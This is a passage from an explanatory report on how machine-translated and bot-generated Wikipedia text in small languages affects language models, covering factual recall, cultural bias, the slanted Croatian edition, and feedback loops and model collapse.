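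- Arabic, Hebrew and Maltese
- Tamil, Telugu and Kannada
- Indonesian, Malay and Javanese
- Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Zulu

Each model had 125 million parameters and trained on up to one gigabyte of text. Kunz measured their *perplexity* on native English web pages. Lower perplexity means a model predicts the text better. A grammar test checked whether the model gave a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty one, so guessing would score 50%.

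| Source of the English text | Perplexity | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Native English | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Swedish | 21.0 | 74.4% |
| Tamil | 25.2 | 73.5% |
| Arabic | 23.5 | 70.9% |
| Javanese | 24.7 | 69.0% |
| Northern Sámi (under 1 GB) | 55.3 | 66.9% |
| Upper Sorbian (under 1 GB) | 73.3 | 62.8% |

No translated corpus matched native English on either measure at this size. The perplexity gap is somewhat exaggerated because the native model trained on pages from the same collection as the test. On news, the gap was smaller, with a perplexity of 11.8 for native English and 13.3 for the best translations. Northern Sámi and Upper Sorbian did badly partly because they had too little text. When every model had only 100 megabytes, they still had the two worst perplexities, but Northern Sámi matched native English on the grammar test, at about 67%.

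Native English was also more varied. A 100-megabyte sample contained about 836,000 different words, while the translated samples had between 351,000 and 611,000.

The better the translator handled a source language, the better the resulting model predicted native English (a correlation of about 0.8). Translation quality didn't predict grammar scores, which depended more on how similar the source language's sentence structure was to that of English (a correlation of 0.61 among models trained on a full gigabyte). This suggests that a Faroese model might learn better grammar from text translated from Icelandic than from English, if a good enough translator exists.

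The source languages left traces in the translations, and the models learned them. A model trained on translations from one language was better at predicting translations from a similar language, which is why Kunz calls the translations "dialects". A Wikipedia edition translated entirely from English would have only one such dialect.

Kunz considers these results close to an upper bound, because machines translate into English better than into small languages. A Fulfulde or Greenlandic model would probably lose more.

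### How a polluted edition differs

The successful experiments had several advantages that a small Wikipedia edition usually lacks.

A competent translator matters most. Even with filtering, Doshi and colleagues' English model scored only 60.5 when trained on text translated from Gujarati, against 68.6 for text from Hindi and 70.9 for native English. They suggest weaker translation as one reason. But there is no clear minimum score for a translator. Velasco and Roque's English-to-Tamil translator scored only 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, and the translated text still gave their Tamil models a useful start. BLEU counts matching words, so it may underrate translations into a language like Tamil, whose words are long and take many forms. Having speakers read the output makes more sense than relying on a cut-off.

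*The African Languages Lab* (2025) reports that machine translation into Fulfulde barely worked before its researchers trained a system specifically on African languages. Articles that editors translated with earlier general-purpose systems may therefore be much worse than translations a developer could make today. If the page history identifies the original article, translating that article again may be better than keeping the old translation.

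The choice of texts to translate matters too. Idahl and colleagues started from highly rated documents, while a Wikipedia edition contains whatever its editors chose to translate. Simplifying the texts before translating them doesn't seem to help. It made Velasco and Roque's models worse at predicting native text, probably because the simplified English was less varied.

Researchers who translate text by machine also know which of their text is translated. Idahl and colleagues record the original document for every translation, so a developer can remove or replace any translation. Wikipedia's tag covers only articles that editors made with its own translation tool. The label can stay in a separate file instead of the training text. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) reports that, once the researchers had removed the worst translations, a translation system did slightly better without a marker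 in its training text.

Finally, these experiments used far more native text than "a little native text" suggests. For Hindi, Doshi and colleagues' extra 10% was about 240 million tokens. Velasco and Roque added one billion native tokens in Indonesian and 2.5 billion in Tamil. Their Tamil models predicted native text better than models trained on five billion native tokens alone, so translation can greatly reduce the amount of native text needed. But the whole Northern Sámi Wikipedia has only about 400,000 words, far less than any of these amounts.

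### Languages as poorly served as Greenlandic or Fulfulde

None of these experiments trained a model on text translated into Greenlandic, which has long words that translators must build correctly from many pieces. MultiSynt/MT includes Maltese and Irish, but Idahl and colleagues say its usefulness for the languages with the least text is still unverified.

The closest evidence comes from *SIB-200* (2023), the test of sorting sentences by topic. Adelani, Liu and colleagues adapted one model to 61 African languages. For a second model, they added machine-translated text in 34 languages that each had less than 10 megabytes of text. *ANGOFA* (2024), which reused this method for Angolan languages, describes the source text for the translations as English news commentary with over 600,000 sentences.

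| Language | First model | With translated text added | Simple classifier, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuer | 46.2 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | 62.5 | 70.0 | 58.9 |

Nuer, a language of South Sudan and Ethiopia, comes closest to a test of translated text against no text, because the first model was not trained on Nuer. The gain is large, but a simple classifier had already beaten the first model. Both models were trained on Fulfulde, so its gain is harder to attribute to the translations. Scores fell for some languages, including Bemba, which dropped from 80.8 to 73.6.

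This is good evidence that translated text can help a model recognise topics in a language with very few resources, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the model could write a natural Fulfulde sentence.

### A procedure for keeping, down-weighting or dropping text

To *down-weight* text is to show it to the model less often than the rest. No experiment has established the best weights for a polluted edition, so these steps give a starting point:

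1. Count the native words available, including those outside Wikipedia. *BYOL* advises against training a model on a language with fewer than about five million words of web text, though its researchers call this limit approximate.
2. Separate native, template and translated articles using the page histories. Where the translation tool recorded how much an editor changed, use that to divide the translations further.
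3. Have speakers read a random sample from each group. Judge the groups separately, because an average would hide a good group among bad ones.
4. Keep native text and well-corrected translations. Down-weight translations that are understandable but unnatural, and keep only a few examples of each template. Drop text that speakers can't understand, along with articles that are in the wrong language or make seriously false claims.
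5. Show the model the translated and template text early, and finish with native text.
6. Train a second model without the translations, and compare the two on native text from outside Wikipedia. Keep the translations only if they help.

By step 4, most of the old Greenlandic edition is worse than no text. Nobody has tested this directly, but nonsense words can't teach a model real vocabulary, and they make the model more likely to produce nonsense.

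### A worked case

A hypothetical edition has 12 million words: 2 million in native articles, 6 million in template articles and 4 million in translations. The 120,000 template articles have 50 words each and come from 40 templates. The developer also has 4 million words from newspapers, which brings the native total to 6 million, just above *BYOL*'s limit.

After speakers read samples, the developer divides the translations into 1 million words of well-corrected text, 2 million words of understandable but unnatural text, and 1 million words of text that makes no sense. A "pass" means training on the text once.

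| Text | Words | Model trained from scratch | Existing model being adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 6 million | Keep, 4 passes | Keep, 4 passes |
| Well-corrected translations | 1 million | Keep, 4 passes | Down-weight, 2 passes |
| Unnatural translations | 2 million | Down-weight, 1 pass | Drop |
| Unintelligible translations | 1 million | Drop | Drop |
| Template articles | 6 million | Down-weight, 100 per template, 1 pass | Down-weight, 10 per template, 1 pass |

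Training the model from scratch uses 24 million native words, 6 million translated words and 200,000 words from templates. Native text makes up 79% of this total, but would have made up only 37.5% if the developer had combined the newspapers with the raw edition.

The existing model is trained on 24 million native words, 2 million translated ones and 20,000 from templates, so 92% of these words are native. It also needs some text in a language it was already trained on, so that it doesn't lose its earlier abilities. With *BYOL*'s proportions, English would make up a third of the total, or about 13 million words.

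The model trained from scratch gets more of the doubtful text because it has no other source of vocabulary. The existing model has already learned about subjects such as vaccines and volcanoes in English and mainly needs to learn how people write the language. The Acehnese results weakly support this approach, since filtering hurt the small model and helped the adapted one. If a current machine translator does well in the speakers' check, the developer could also retranslate the originals of the 3 million words in the two worse groups and test whether the new versions help.

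Without the newspapers, only 2 million native words would remain, and *BYOL* would advise against training. It would instead suggest translating each question into English, having an existing model answer, and translating the answer back. In Inuktitut, translating multiple-choice questions into English raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.6 points and GPT-5's by 11.5. But multiple-choice questions don't require translating an answer back into Inuktitut, which is harder than translating into English. *BYOL*'s translator scored 32.8 on BLEU into English and 16.3 into Inuktitut.

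## Testing what a model learns about the world and which values it expresses

Sorting text by how natural it sounds doesn't check its content, and a fluent article may be false. An edition may be accurate but describe thousands of foreign hills and hardly any local history, and a translated article may reflect the original writer's outlook. These effects need separate tests, because a model can name every capital correctly and still give little correct information about the region where its users live, or describe a war from only one side's point of view.

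### Factual recall

A model can learn a false statement as easily as a correct one, and translation software can introduce false statements into correct articles. OPUS pairs a Cebuano template sentence about the Stuhlmann Pass, a mountain pass in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with an English sentence in which the pass "was purchased". In another pair, 4.2 km becomes 4.2 miles instead of about 2.6.

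Researchers usually test factual recall by hiding a word in a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and checking the model's answer. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) applied this test to multilingual BERT in 53 languages, including Cebuano. The model suits the purpose because Google trained it only on Wikipedia. Many names had no translation in the smaller languages, so the researchers divided the model's score in each language by its English score on the same facts. This ratio was below 60% in 32 languages and about 20% in the lowest-scoring language.

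A low score has several possible causes. The edition may contain little text or false text, or the model may have learned the fact but fail to produce a grammatical answer. When multilingual BERT could answer with any words, it averaged 3% on answers that its tokenizer splits into several pieces. When it had to choose from a list of answers of the right type, such as cities, it averaged 17%. The questions may also be faulty, since Google Translate produced them and native speakers checked only the German, Hindi and Japanese ones.

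The language of the question also affected the answer. These are the countries that the model named most often when completing "X was created in ___" for the same set of things:

| Language of the question | Most frequent answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| English | Japan (170) | Italy (56) |
| German | Germany (217) | Japan (70) |
| Italian | Italy (167) | Japan (92) |
| Dutch | Netherlands (172) | Italy (50) |

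The most common answer across all languages was correct 41.1% of the time, compared with 35.0% for questions in English alone. Kassner and colleagues think this is partly because answers in each language are biased toward that language's own country, and combining the languages cancels out these biases.

In *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote questions by hand in 23 languages, including Cebuano, Waray, Tagalog and Yorùbá. The three multilingual models they tested got less than 15% right even in English and Spanish, and less than 5% in some low-resource languages, such as Yorùbá. Of the facts that the models recalled in any language, they recalled almost half in only one. In models like these, a correct English article may therefore do little to offset a false one in Yorùbá.

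Current models are much better, as Anthropic's Yorùbá scores suggest. But exam questions rarely cover subjects like a small village in Cyprus, and a polluted Wikipedia edition may be one of the few sources on them in a model's training data.

None of these tests shows whether a model learned a particular error from Wikipedia. To check, a developer could ask the model about false statements that an audit has found in the edition. If it gives the edition's wrong answers much more often than a model trained without the edition, it probably learned them there. Writing new questions about the speakers' own region would also help, because *DLAMA* (2023) cautions that translating facts from a test designed for English models may bias what the test covers.

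### Models trained on three Arabic editions

In *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating Wikipedia's effect on factual recall. They trained a model of the same design on each of the Arabic editions, using dumps from January 2023. They gave each model 160 sentences, each missing a word, about the capitals, currencies, nationalities and continents of 20 Arab states. A model's answer counted as correct if the missing word was among its top 10 or top 100 guesses.

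| Training text | Words | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 258.7 million | 43.12% | 50.62% |
| Standard Arabic without bot-created articles | 250.4 million | 45.62% | 53.12% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 65.6 million | 8.12% | 35.00% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 0.7 million | 0% | 0.62% |

The Egyptian Arabic edition had more articles than the Standard Arabic one but did far worse. Alshahrani and colleagues attribute this to its template translations and conclude that a corpus has to be both large and written by native speakers.

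That may be right, but the Egyptian edition also had only a quarter as many words as the standard edition. The example questions are also in standard Arabic, which favours the model trained on the standard edition. Training another model on 65.6 million words from the standard edition would show how much of the gap comes from size. The Moroccan result is almost no evidence about quality, because 0.7 million words are too few to train such a model on any text.

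The comparison with and without bot-created articles is fairer. Removing them cut the article count by 40% but the word count by only 3%, so a large effect would have been surprising. Accuracy rose from 43.12% to 45.62%, which is four more correct answers out of 160. Word embeddings did about as well with the bot articles as without them. These articles evidently added little knowledge of Arab states, but the evidence that they did harm is weak.

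The paper also concludes that models trained on automated text "lack cultural richness". Its questions about capitals and currencies can't test that.

### Which subjects an edition covers

A model learns most about subjects that come up often in its training text. The clearest comparison of subjects is wikihistories' *How Australian places are represented on Wikipedia*, by a team including Heather Ford of the University of Technology Sydney.

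The team found 35,077 Australian places with an article in the English edition. The Cebuano edition covers far more because of Lsjbot. Tens of thousands of these places, such as Molecap Hill and Dindum Island, have an article only in Cebuano.

The English articles cluster around Australia's big cities and thin out towards its dry centre. The Cebuano ones are spread more evenly and are more often about hills, lakes and other natural features. Human edits in the English edition are even more concentrated than the articles. Cities make up 0.24% of its Australian places but have received 5% of the human edits, or about 21 times as many per article as the average place.

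wikihistories calls the English edition's picture of Australia human-centred and neo-colonial, since it is organised around the towns and boundaries that European settlers created. The Cebuano edition avoids some of this, but it isn't neutral. Like the English edition, it treats a place as a named point with coordinates, which doesn't fit many of the ways in which Australia's First Nations people understand places. As Ford told Phiddian, "it matters which encyclopaedia you're looking at".

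The researchers compared articles but did not test a model. A simple test would be to ask a model trained on the Cebuano edition 100 questions about places in Australia and 100 equally difficult ones about places in the Philippines. The two scores should be reported separately, because a single average could hide poor accuracy on Cebu behind good accuracy on Australian lakes.

A Wikipedia edition made entirely of faithful translations from English would cite none of the 2.3 million research publications that Taylor found cited only in non-English editions, about 43% of the 5.4 million in the study. Taylor infers from these citations, without testing any models, that training on English alone risks giving models an English-centred bias.

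Even when the English edition lacks a citation, it may report the same finding from another source. The figures also mostly describe large editions. A similar but smaller analysis, *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias*, included only languages with at least 80,000 citations, more than many small editions could supply. The practical lesson for a developer who plans to translate articles for training is to take them from several large editions.

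### Arab and Western names in Arabic models

A faithful translation of a Wikipedia article can also carry over its framing, and language editions often frame the same event differently. In 1995, the Bosnian Serb army massacred Bosniaks at Srebrenica. Research on the Wikipedia articles about these events found that the Dutch article focused on the "fall" of the town and the English one on the "massacre" that followed, while the Croatian and Bosnian ones described a genocide.

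Alshahrani, Wali and Matthews (2022), in *Learning From Arabic Corpora But Not Always From Arabic Speakers*, argue that writers express their values when they choose which articles to write and which facts to include. On this view, even a perfect translation into Egyptian Arabic would not represent Egyptians, because somebody else made those choices. The argument is reasonable, but the paper did not test whether a model picks up those values.

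*Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models understand cultural context. The researchers collected 628 sentences from Arabic posts on Twitter and removed a name or other item from each. They also listed 20,368 possible replacements, including foods, drinks, clothes, authors and places of worship, each associated with either Arab or Western culture. In one sentence, the missing item is the place where the writer was praying when the recitation of the Quran captivated their heart. A model that understands the context should prefer a mosque to a church.

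The researchers paired every Arab item with every Western one and calculated

bias score = pairs in which the model finds the Western item more likely ÷ all pairs

Two Arab foods and two Western ones make four pairs, so a model that prefers the Western food in three of them scores 75%. On the 250 sentences with a clearly Arab context, the score should be close to 0%. Most of the models scored between 40% and 60%, about the same as on sentences with no cultural context.

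To look for a cause, Naous and colleagues trained very simple models, which predict a word from the three before it, on six Arabic corpora. Such a model does little more than count phrases, so its score mainly reflects what the corpus contains. Arabic Wikipedia was the most Western, followed by international news and then web pages. Local news and tweets were the least Western. The researchers attribute Wikipedia's result mostly to its large share of articles on Western subjects.

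Their list of cities shows how strong this skew can be. Of the places with an Arabic name in Wikidata, the source of the list, about 9,500 were in North America, 1,500 in Europe and only 1,000 in the Arab world.

The result is a good reason not to rely on Wikipedia alone to train an Arabic model, but it is evidence about the topics covered more than about values. An original article on London by an Egyptian writer makes the corpus more Western by this measure, whatever the article's point of view. Similarly, if a model suggests the wrong drink after prayer, it has made an error about the setting, which doesn't show what values it expresses on religion or family.

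In another test, which came closer to measuring a model's outlook, the researchers asked for stories in Arabic. Models such as GPT-4 used "poor" more often for characters with Arab names and "wealthy" more often for those with Western names. The researchers did not trace these stereotypes to any corpus, which they said would require counting how often such names and themes occur together.

### Fluent text with a slant: the Croatian edition

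People can slant an edition without bots or translation. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 until 2020. The administrators introduced far-right bias and disinformation, and when people objected, they reversed those people's edits or blocked them.

One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the Croatian fascists who governed a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave the low death tolls of known deniers the same weight as historians' estimates.

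Fluent Croatian speakers wrote this text and cited sources, so it would pass every filter that looks for repetition, foreign scripts, machine translation or unnatural wording. Google released multilingual BERT, which covers Croatian, in 2018, so it trained the model on the edition while this group controlled it. Kharazian and colleagues studied the edition through interviews and did not test whether any model repeated its claims.

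A random sample can easily miss slanted articles. If 1% of the articles in the Croatian edition were slanted, a random sample of 100 would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none. It is better to choose articles on contested subjects, such as wars, borders and minorities, and compare them with other editions and with historians' work. Comparing editions is fairly easy for Croatian, because a Croatian reader can also read the Bosnian edition and much of the Serbian one.

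A small number of editors is not a reliable warning sign either. The Croatian edition averaged 181 active editors a month and the Bosnian one only 44, yet the Bosnian edition does not seem to have had the same problem. The researchers concluded from the interviews that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was a valuable target, was slow to open its positions of power to newcomers, and relied more on personal ties than on formal rules. Editors had also complained about it publicly for years on Meta-Wiki, the site used to coordinate Wikimedia's projects. Before using an edition, a developer can search there for similar complaints about it.

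### English data and later training

The values a chatbot expresses in a small language may depend little on that language's Wikipedia. Most of the chatbot's pretraining text is in English and other large languages. Developers then train it further on example conversations and ratings of its answers, which strongly affect how it answers moral questions.

Naous and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. Most of the multilingual models they tested were more biased toward Western items than the models trained only on Arabic. Naous and colleagues also cite two studies from 2023 in which models' answers to cultural surveys in Chinese, Korean or Slovak tended to reflect Western values. Chinese and Korean have plenty of native text, so low-quality Wikipedia articles are unlikely to be the cause in those two languages.

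But the models trained only on Arabic also had high scores, so a model can prefer Western items without training on English text. Arabic text does have some English influence, though. The researchers cite evidence that much of the web is machine-translated, which might explain why their Arabic web corpus was so Western.

Later training can bring in an outlook by the same route. *Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of open models built mainly for Arabic. To prepare example conversations in Egyptian Arabic, the developers translated a filtered selection from TULU, a collection of mostly English examples. They also used the Egyptian Wikipedia to make exercises in translating long documents, so text from a polluted edition can enter a model at this stage too.

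Bias can also differ between varieties of one language. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) measured bias against marginalised groups in a model trained on Arabic dialects. The score was 0.576 in Egyptian Arabic and 0.341 in standard Arabic. The paper suggests that people in the richer Gulf states write more of the dialect text online, leaving Egyptian under-represented. It treats Wikipedia and web pages as one source, so we can't tell what Wikipedia contributed to the result. The difference is still a good reason to test a model in the variety its users speak.

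None of these studies isolates Wikipedia's effect on the values a model expresses. In a large chatbot, those values more likely come from English data and later training. A Wikipedia edition could matter more in a small model trained mainly on that edition, because there is much less other text to outweigh it.

### An experiment on values

To test how a small-language Wikipedia edition affects what a model learns about the world and which values it expresses, researchers would need to train matched models with and without it. Every model would get the same English text and the same native-language text from outside Wikipedia, such as newspapers and novels. The first model would get nothing more, the second would also get the raw edition, and the third would instead get other native-language text with the same number of words as the edition. The third model would control for the possibility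 that extra text of any kind changes a model's answers.

The researchers would have to remove copies of the edition from the web text, use one tokenizer for all the models and repeat each training run several times.

Native speakers should write the questions in their own language, since a translated survey may leave out issues that matter to them. Enough of them should also answer the questions to show where they disagree. A model trained only on running text may not answer questions properly, but researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to different written answers. After further training, it can write its own answers, and speakers can judge them without knowing which model wrote them.

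To separate the effect of later training, the researchers would test every model before and after training it on the same set of example conversations. The conversations must not include anything made from the Wikipedia edition. Ideally, the researchers would do this once with conversations translated from English and once with conversations written by native speakers.

Suppose that most speakers of the language choose one answer to each question and most Americans choose another. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chooses the American answer, using invented numbers.

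| Model | Before later training | After training on translated English conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Without the edition | 30% | 55% |
| With the raw edition | 38% | 56% |
| With the same amount of other native text | 28% | 55% |

Here, training on the edition moves the model eight points towards the American answers, leaving it ten points closer to them than training on an equal amount of other native text does. Later training moves all the models much further and nearly closes the gap between them. Given results like these, a developer worried about values should spend money on native conversations before cleaning the edition. If later training left the gap at eight points, cleaning the edition would be worthwhile too.

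Lsjbot's articles on lakes and beetles express few opinions, so the Cebuano edition would be a poor place to look for an effect on values. An edition with many translated articles on history, religion and politics would be a better test of whether a model picks up an outlook from the language the articles were translated from. To test the effect of a deliberate slant, researchers could train one model on a 2019 dump of the Croatian edition and another on the same dump with the slanted articles corrected, then ask both about Jasenovac.

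## Judging whether errors feed back into later training data

Judah argues that the errors a model learns from a Wikipedia edition also feed back into later training, because people post the model's mistakes on Wikipedia and the next machine translators learn from them. The headline of Judah's article calls this a "doom spiral".

The claim that errors feed back into later training data is true only if six steps all occur. In the table, "measured" means somebody counted or tested the step, "reported" means editors or speakers described it, and "inferred" means it follows from other facts but nobody has observed it.

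| Link | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A translator makes errors | Measured | Low test scores in Inuktitut and other small languages |
| Someone posts the output | Measured for the web, mostly reported for Wikipedia | Studies of web crawls; editors' estimates for Fulfulde and Igbo |
| The text stays online | Reported | Single cases, such as the old Greenlandic articles |
| A developer collects it | Measured | Wikipedia pages in FineWeb2 and other corpora |
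| It survives filtering | Measured | Machine-translated Yiddish pages in mC4 |
| It worsens the next translator | Measured in a laboratory, inferred for Wikipedia | Google's work on Greenlandic |

Nobody seems to have measured how long a mistranslation lasts in a small edition. But it only has to last until the next crawl.

### Translated text on the wider web

Machine-translated text also accumulates outside Wikipedia. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for it across Common Crawl. They took pairs of sentences that a program had matched as translations of each other and merged the pairs into groups. For example, "hello", "hola" and "olá" form a group of three languages. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

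| Languages in the group | Share of sentences | Translation quality | English sentences classed as conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 22.5% |
| 3–4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 29.9% |
| 5–7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 40.1% |

The quality scores come from a program trained on people's ratings of translations. They fall as the number of languages in a group of translations rises, which suggests machines produced most of the translations in the larger groups. The average group size was 8.6 in the ten languages with the least text and 4.0 in the ten with the most.

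By these figures, 57.1% of the translated sentences belong to groups of three or more languages. Only 9.4% of the English sentences and 17.5% of the French sentences in the crawls had any translation.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that machines wrote a large fraction of all web text in the smaller languages. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. They scored quality only for translations between five large languages. They had no total sentence counts for the 36 smallest languages, so they couldn't calculate what share of the sentences was translated. The crawls also date from December 2017 to February 2020, before ChatGPT. The researchers don't expect the pattern to hold in languages that had no machine translator at the time of the crawls.

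The texts chosen for translation were also poor. The researchers searched for 100 of the conversation and opinion sentences that existed in many languages, and most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners. Somebody had apparently written these in English to earn advertising money and then translated them in bulk. A small language therefore gets bad translations of low-quality articles.

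Filtering can make this worse. LASER, the program that had matched the sentences, rated machine translations as closer to the original than human translations in all seven language directions tested. A developer who keeps the pairs with the highest scores will therefore tend to keep machine translations.

*MameLoshnLM* reports a 2026 audit of the Yiddish part of mC4. Although mC4 is filtered, at least 29.8% of its 143,708 Yiddish pages appear to be machine-translated, and only 42.2% come from sources known to be native. The researchers checked web addresses and also counted each site's language versions, to avoid misclassifying genuine bilingual newspapers. In samples of 50 sites, the suspected machine-translated sites averaged 25 language versions and the native sites fewer than one.

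Most of the suspect sites offered gambling, games, pornography or filler articles. Native Yiddish speakers now live mainly in strictly Orthodox Jewish communities, which are unlikely to have produced such pages. So the machine-translated Yiddish in mC4 comes mostly from spam sites, and cleaning the Yiddish Wikipedia would not remove it.

### Does polluted text make the next translator worse?

Google has run something close to the full feedback loop within one project. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes a translator that learned most of its languages from untranslated text alone, including 741,000 sentences of Greenlandic. The researchers had it translate millions of sentences into and out of 30 languages, then trained it further on its own output. They measured the result with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of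 characters a translation shares with a human one.

| Greenlandic translator | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on its own output | 29.7 | 23.1 |
| After training on its own output | 39.1 | 27.8 |
| The same, with the output filtered | 39.0 | 35.8 |

The Greenlandic text contained a small amount of Danish, and training the translator on its own output magnified it. A filter checked the language of each translation and translated it back to see whether the result matched the original sentence. This raised the score for translating from English by eight points. Nigerian Pidgin had a similar problem with African-American English and also gained from filtering, but in most languages the filter made little difference.

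This is good evidence that a translator can amplify a flaw in its training text. It is also evidence against a simple spiral in which each round of training makes the translator worse. The translator improved even without the filter, although the Danish reduced the gain.

In *back-translation*, one translator turns real sentences into another language and a second learns to recover the originals. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translators with little initial ability often failed when trained only this way, with some copying the input unchanged and others writing sentences unrelated to it. Mixing in random pairs of sentences from the two languages prevented this if the proportions were right. But no developer would release a translator that only copies its input, so this kind of failure is unlikely to spread through Wikipedia.

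The Yiddish study gives a hint about general language models. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin, including everyday ones such as *efsher* ("perhaps") and *ponim* ("face"), make up 10.2% of the content words on native Yiddish pages but only 3.6% on the machine-translated ones. The researchers took 5,287 Yiddish sentences that had published English translations and had Meta's Llama 3.1 translate the English back into Yiddish. The share of these words fell from 6.2% in the originals to 1.6% in Llama's versions, and *efsher* went from 99 occurrences to none.

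*MameLoshnLM* links this to the machine-translated pages that Llama probably trained on. That may be right, but Llama was also trained on far more German than Yiddish, which could by itself push it towards Germanic words. Further training on native Yiddish raised the share to 4.7%, which shows that better text helps but doesn't show what caused the original shortage. A direct test would be to train two models on equal amounts of Yiddish, one with the translated pages and one without.

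### A simple model of the loop

Even if every link holds, the damage may level off. A small model with invented numbers shows when it does. Let

- q be the share of an edition's text that is flawed
- m be the share of new text that is machine-translated
- a be the translator's error rate when the edition is clean
- b be the amount that a completely flawed edition would add to that rate

The translator's error rate is then a + bq. Suppose that human text is flawless, nobody corrects anything, and each round of new text replaces the old. After one round,

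new q = m(a + bq)

The share stops changing when the new q equals the old one, which happens at

q = ma ÷ (1 − mb)

With m = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.5, an edition that starts clean is 18% flawed after one round, 23.4% after two and 25.0% after three. The flawed share settles at 0.18 ÷ 0.7, or about 26%. Without feedback (b = 0), it would stay at 18%. An edition that keeps its old articles and continues to grow approaches the same value more slowly.

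| Change from the first case | Flawed share of the edition | Translator's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0.6, a = 0.3, b = 0.5) | 26% | 43% |
| No feedback (b = 0) | 18% | 30% |
| Weaker feedback (b = 0.25) | 21% | 35% |
| Better translator (a = 0.15) | 13% | 21% |
| Editors fix half of the flawed translations | 11% | 35% |
| Nearly all new text is translated (m = 0.95) | 54% | 57% |
| The same, with stronger feedback (b = 0.7) | 85% | 90% |

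In the first case, bad translation alone causes most of the flawed text, and feedback adds eight percentage points. "Doom spiral" is too strong a term for that, but it suits the last row, where feedback triples a flawed share that would otherwise be 28.5%. Feedback has this large an effect only when mb is close to 1, meaning that nearly all new text is machine-translated and the translator depends almost entirely on this edition.

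The old Greenlandic edition may have come close to meeting the first condition, but probably not the second. It had only about 1,500 articles, while Google's project had 741,000 Greenlandic sentences, so the edition can have made up only a small part of that text. Nobody has measured b for any language, so the model can't be used to estimate how bad the loop is in any of them. If the model is applied to a translator trained on web text, q should cover all the text in the language that developers collect, not just Wikipedia.

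Correcting translations before publication reduces errors more than the same proportional improvement in the translator, because it also reduces the flawed text that returns to the training data. If editors fix a share c of the flawed translations before publishing them, m becomes m(1 − c) in both places in the formula. Filtering the training data lowers only b. Even a perfect filter would leave this edition 18% flawed, although the next translator would be as good as one trained on clean text.

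Translators can also improve through larger models or text in related languages. If a falls faster than the feedback builds up, each new translator is better than the last despite the loop. But old mistranslations remain until somebody replaces them, so the edition improves more slowly than the translator.

A second kind of feedback would occur if bad articles drove away native writers, so that m rose along with q. With m = 0.6 + 0.4q and the other values as before, the edition settles at about 35% instead of 26%. One administrator suspects that bad articles drove writers away from the Cebuano edition, but this effect is also inferred.

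### Model collapse

The simple model counts errors, but a language model trained on generated text can also lose variety. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on text written by the one before. They call the resulting decline *model collapse*. Rare words and facts disappear first, and after many generations the output has little variety and no longer resembles the original text.

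Part of the cause is chance. If a program counts the words in a corpus of M words and then writes M new ones, choosing each at random in proportion to those counts, a word that occurred k times has a chance of (1 − k/M)^M, or roughly e^(−k), of not appearing in the new text. That is 37% for a word that occurred once and under 1% for one that occurred five times. Once a word is gone, the program can't bring it back. Limits in a language model's design and training procedure add other errors.

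The researchers tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, using English text from Wikipedia. They trained the model on the real articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the later models' perplexity on real articles rose to about 20 to 28 points above the first model's 34. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

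Given a test passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, not all of it sensible, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most such experiments discard the old data, whereas the web mostly keeps old pages and adds new ones. They trained small models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. After each round, they either replaced the training text with stories generated by the latest model or added those stories to all the earlier text. Replacing the text made each generation worse, while adding to it kept the error steady or reduced it at every model size they tried.

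A simplified mathematical version explains the difference. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², and the sum

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds about 1.64. The original data have to be there for this to work. With a growing pile of generated data and no original, the terms shrink only as 1/i, and their sum has no limit, though it grows very slowly.

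The result doesn't always hold. When the researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose a little even though they kept the original data, and details such as glasses disappeared. They also mention earlier work in which a different model, trained on a much smaller dataset, got worse quickly although the data accumulated, an exception that matters most for small languages.

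### Where there is little original text

Keeping the original data is sound advice for English, which has an enormous amount of text from before 2022, but it helps less for a small language.

The most basic condition is that the original text has to exist. Keeping the earliest articles of the old Greenlandic edition would only preserve bad text. A limit on the error also doesn't guarantee that the error is low. If the first model is poor because it had only a few hundred thousand words to learn from, accumulating data can keep later models from getting much worse, but they may still be poor.

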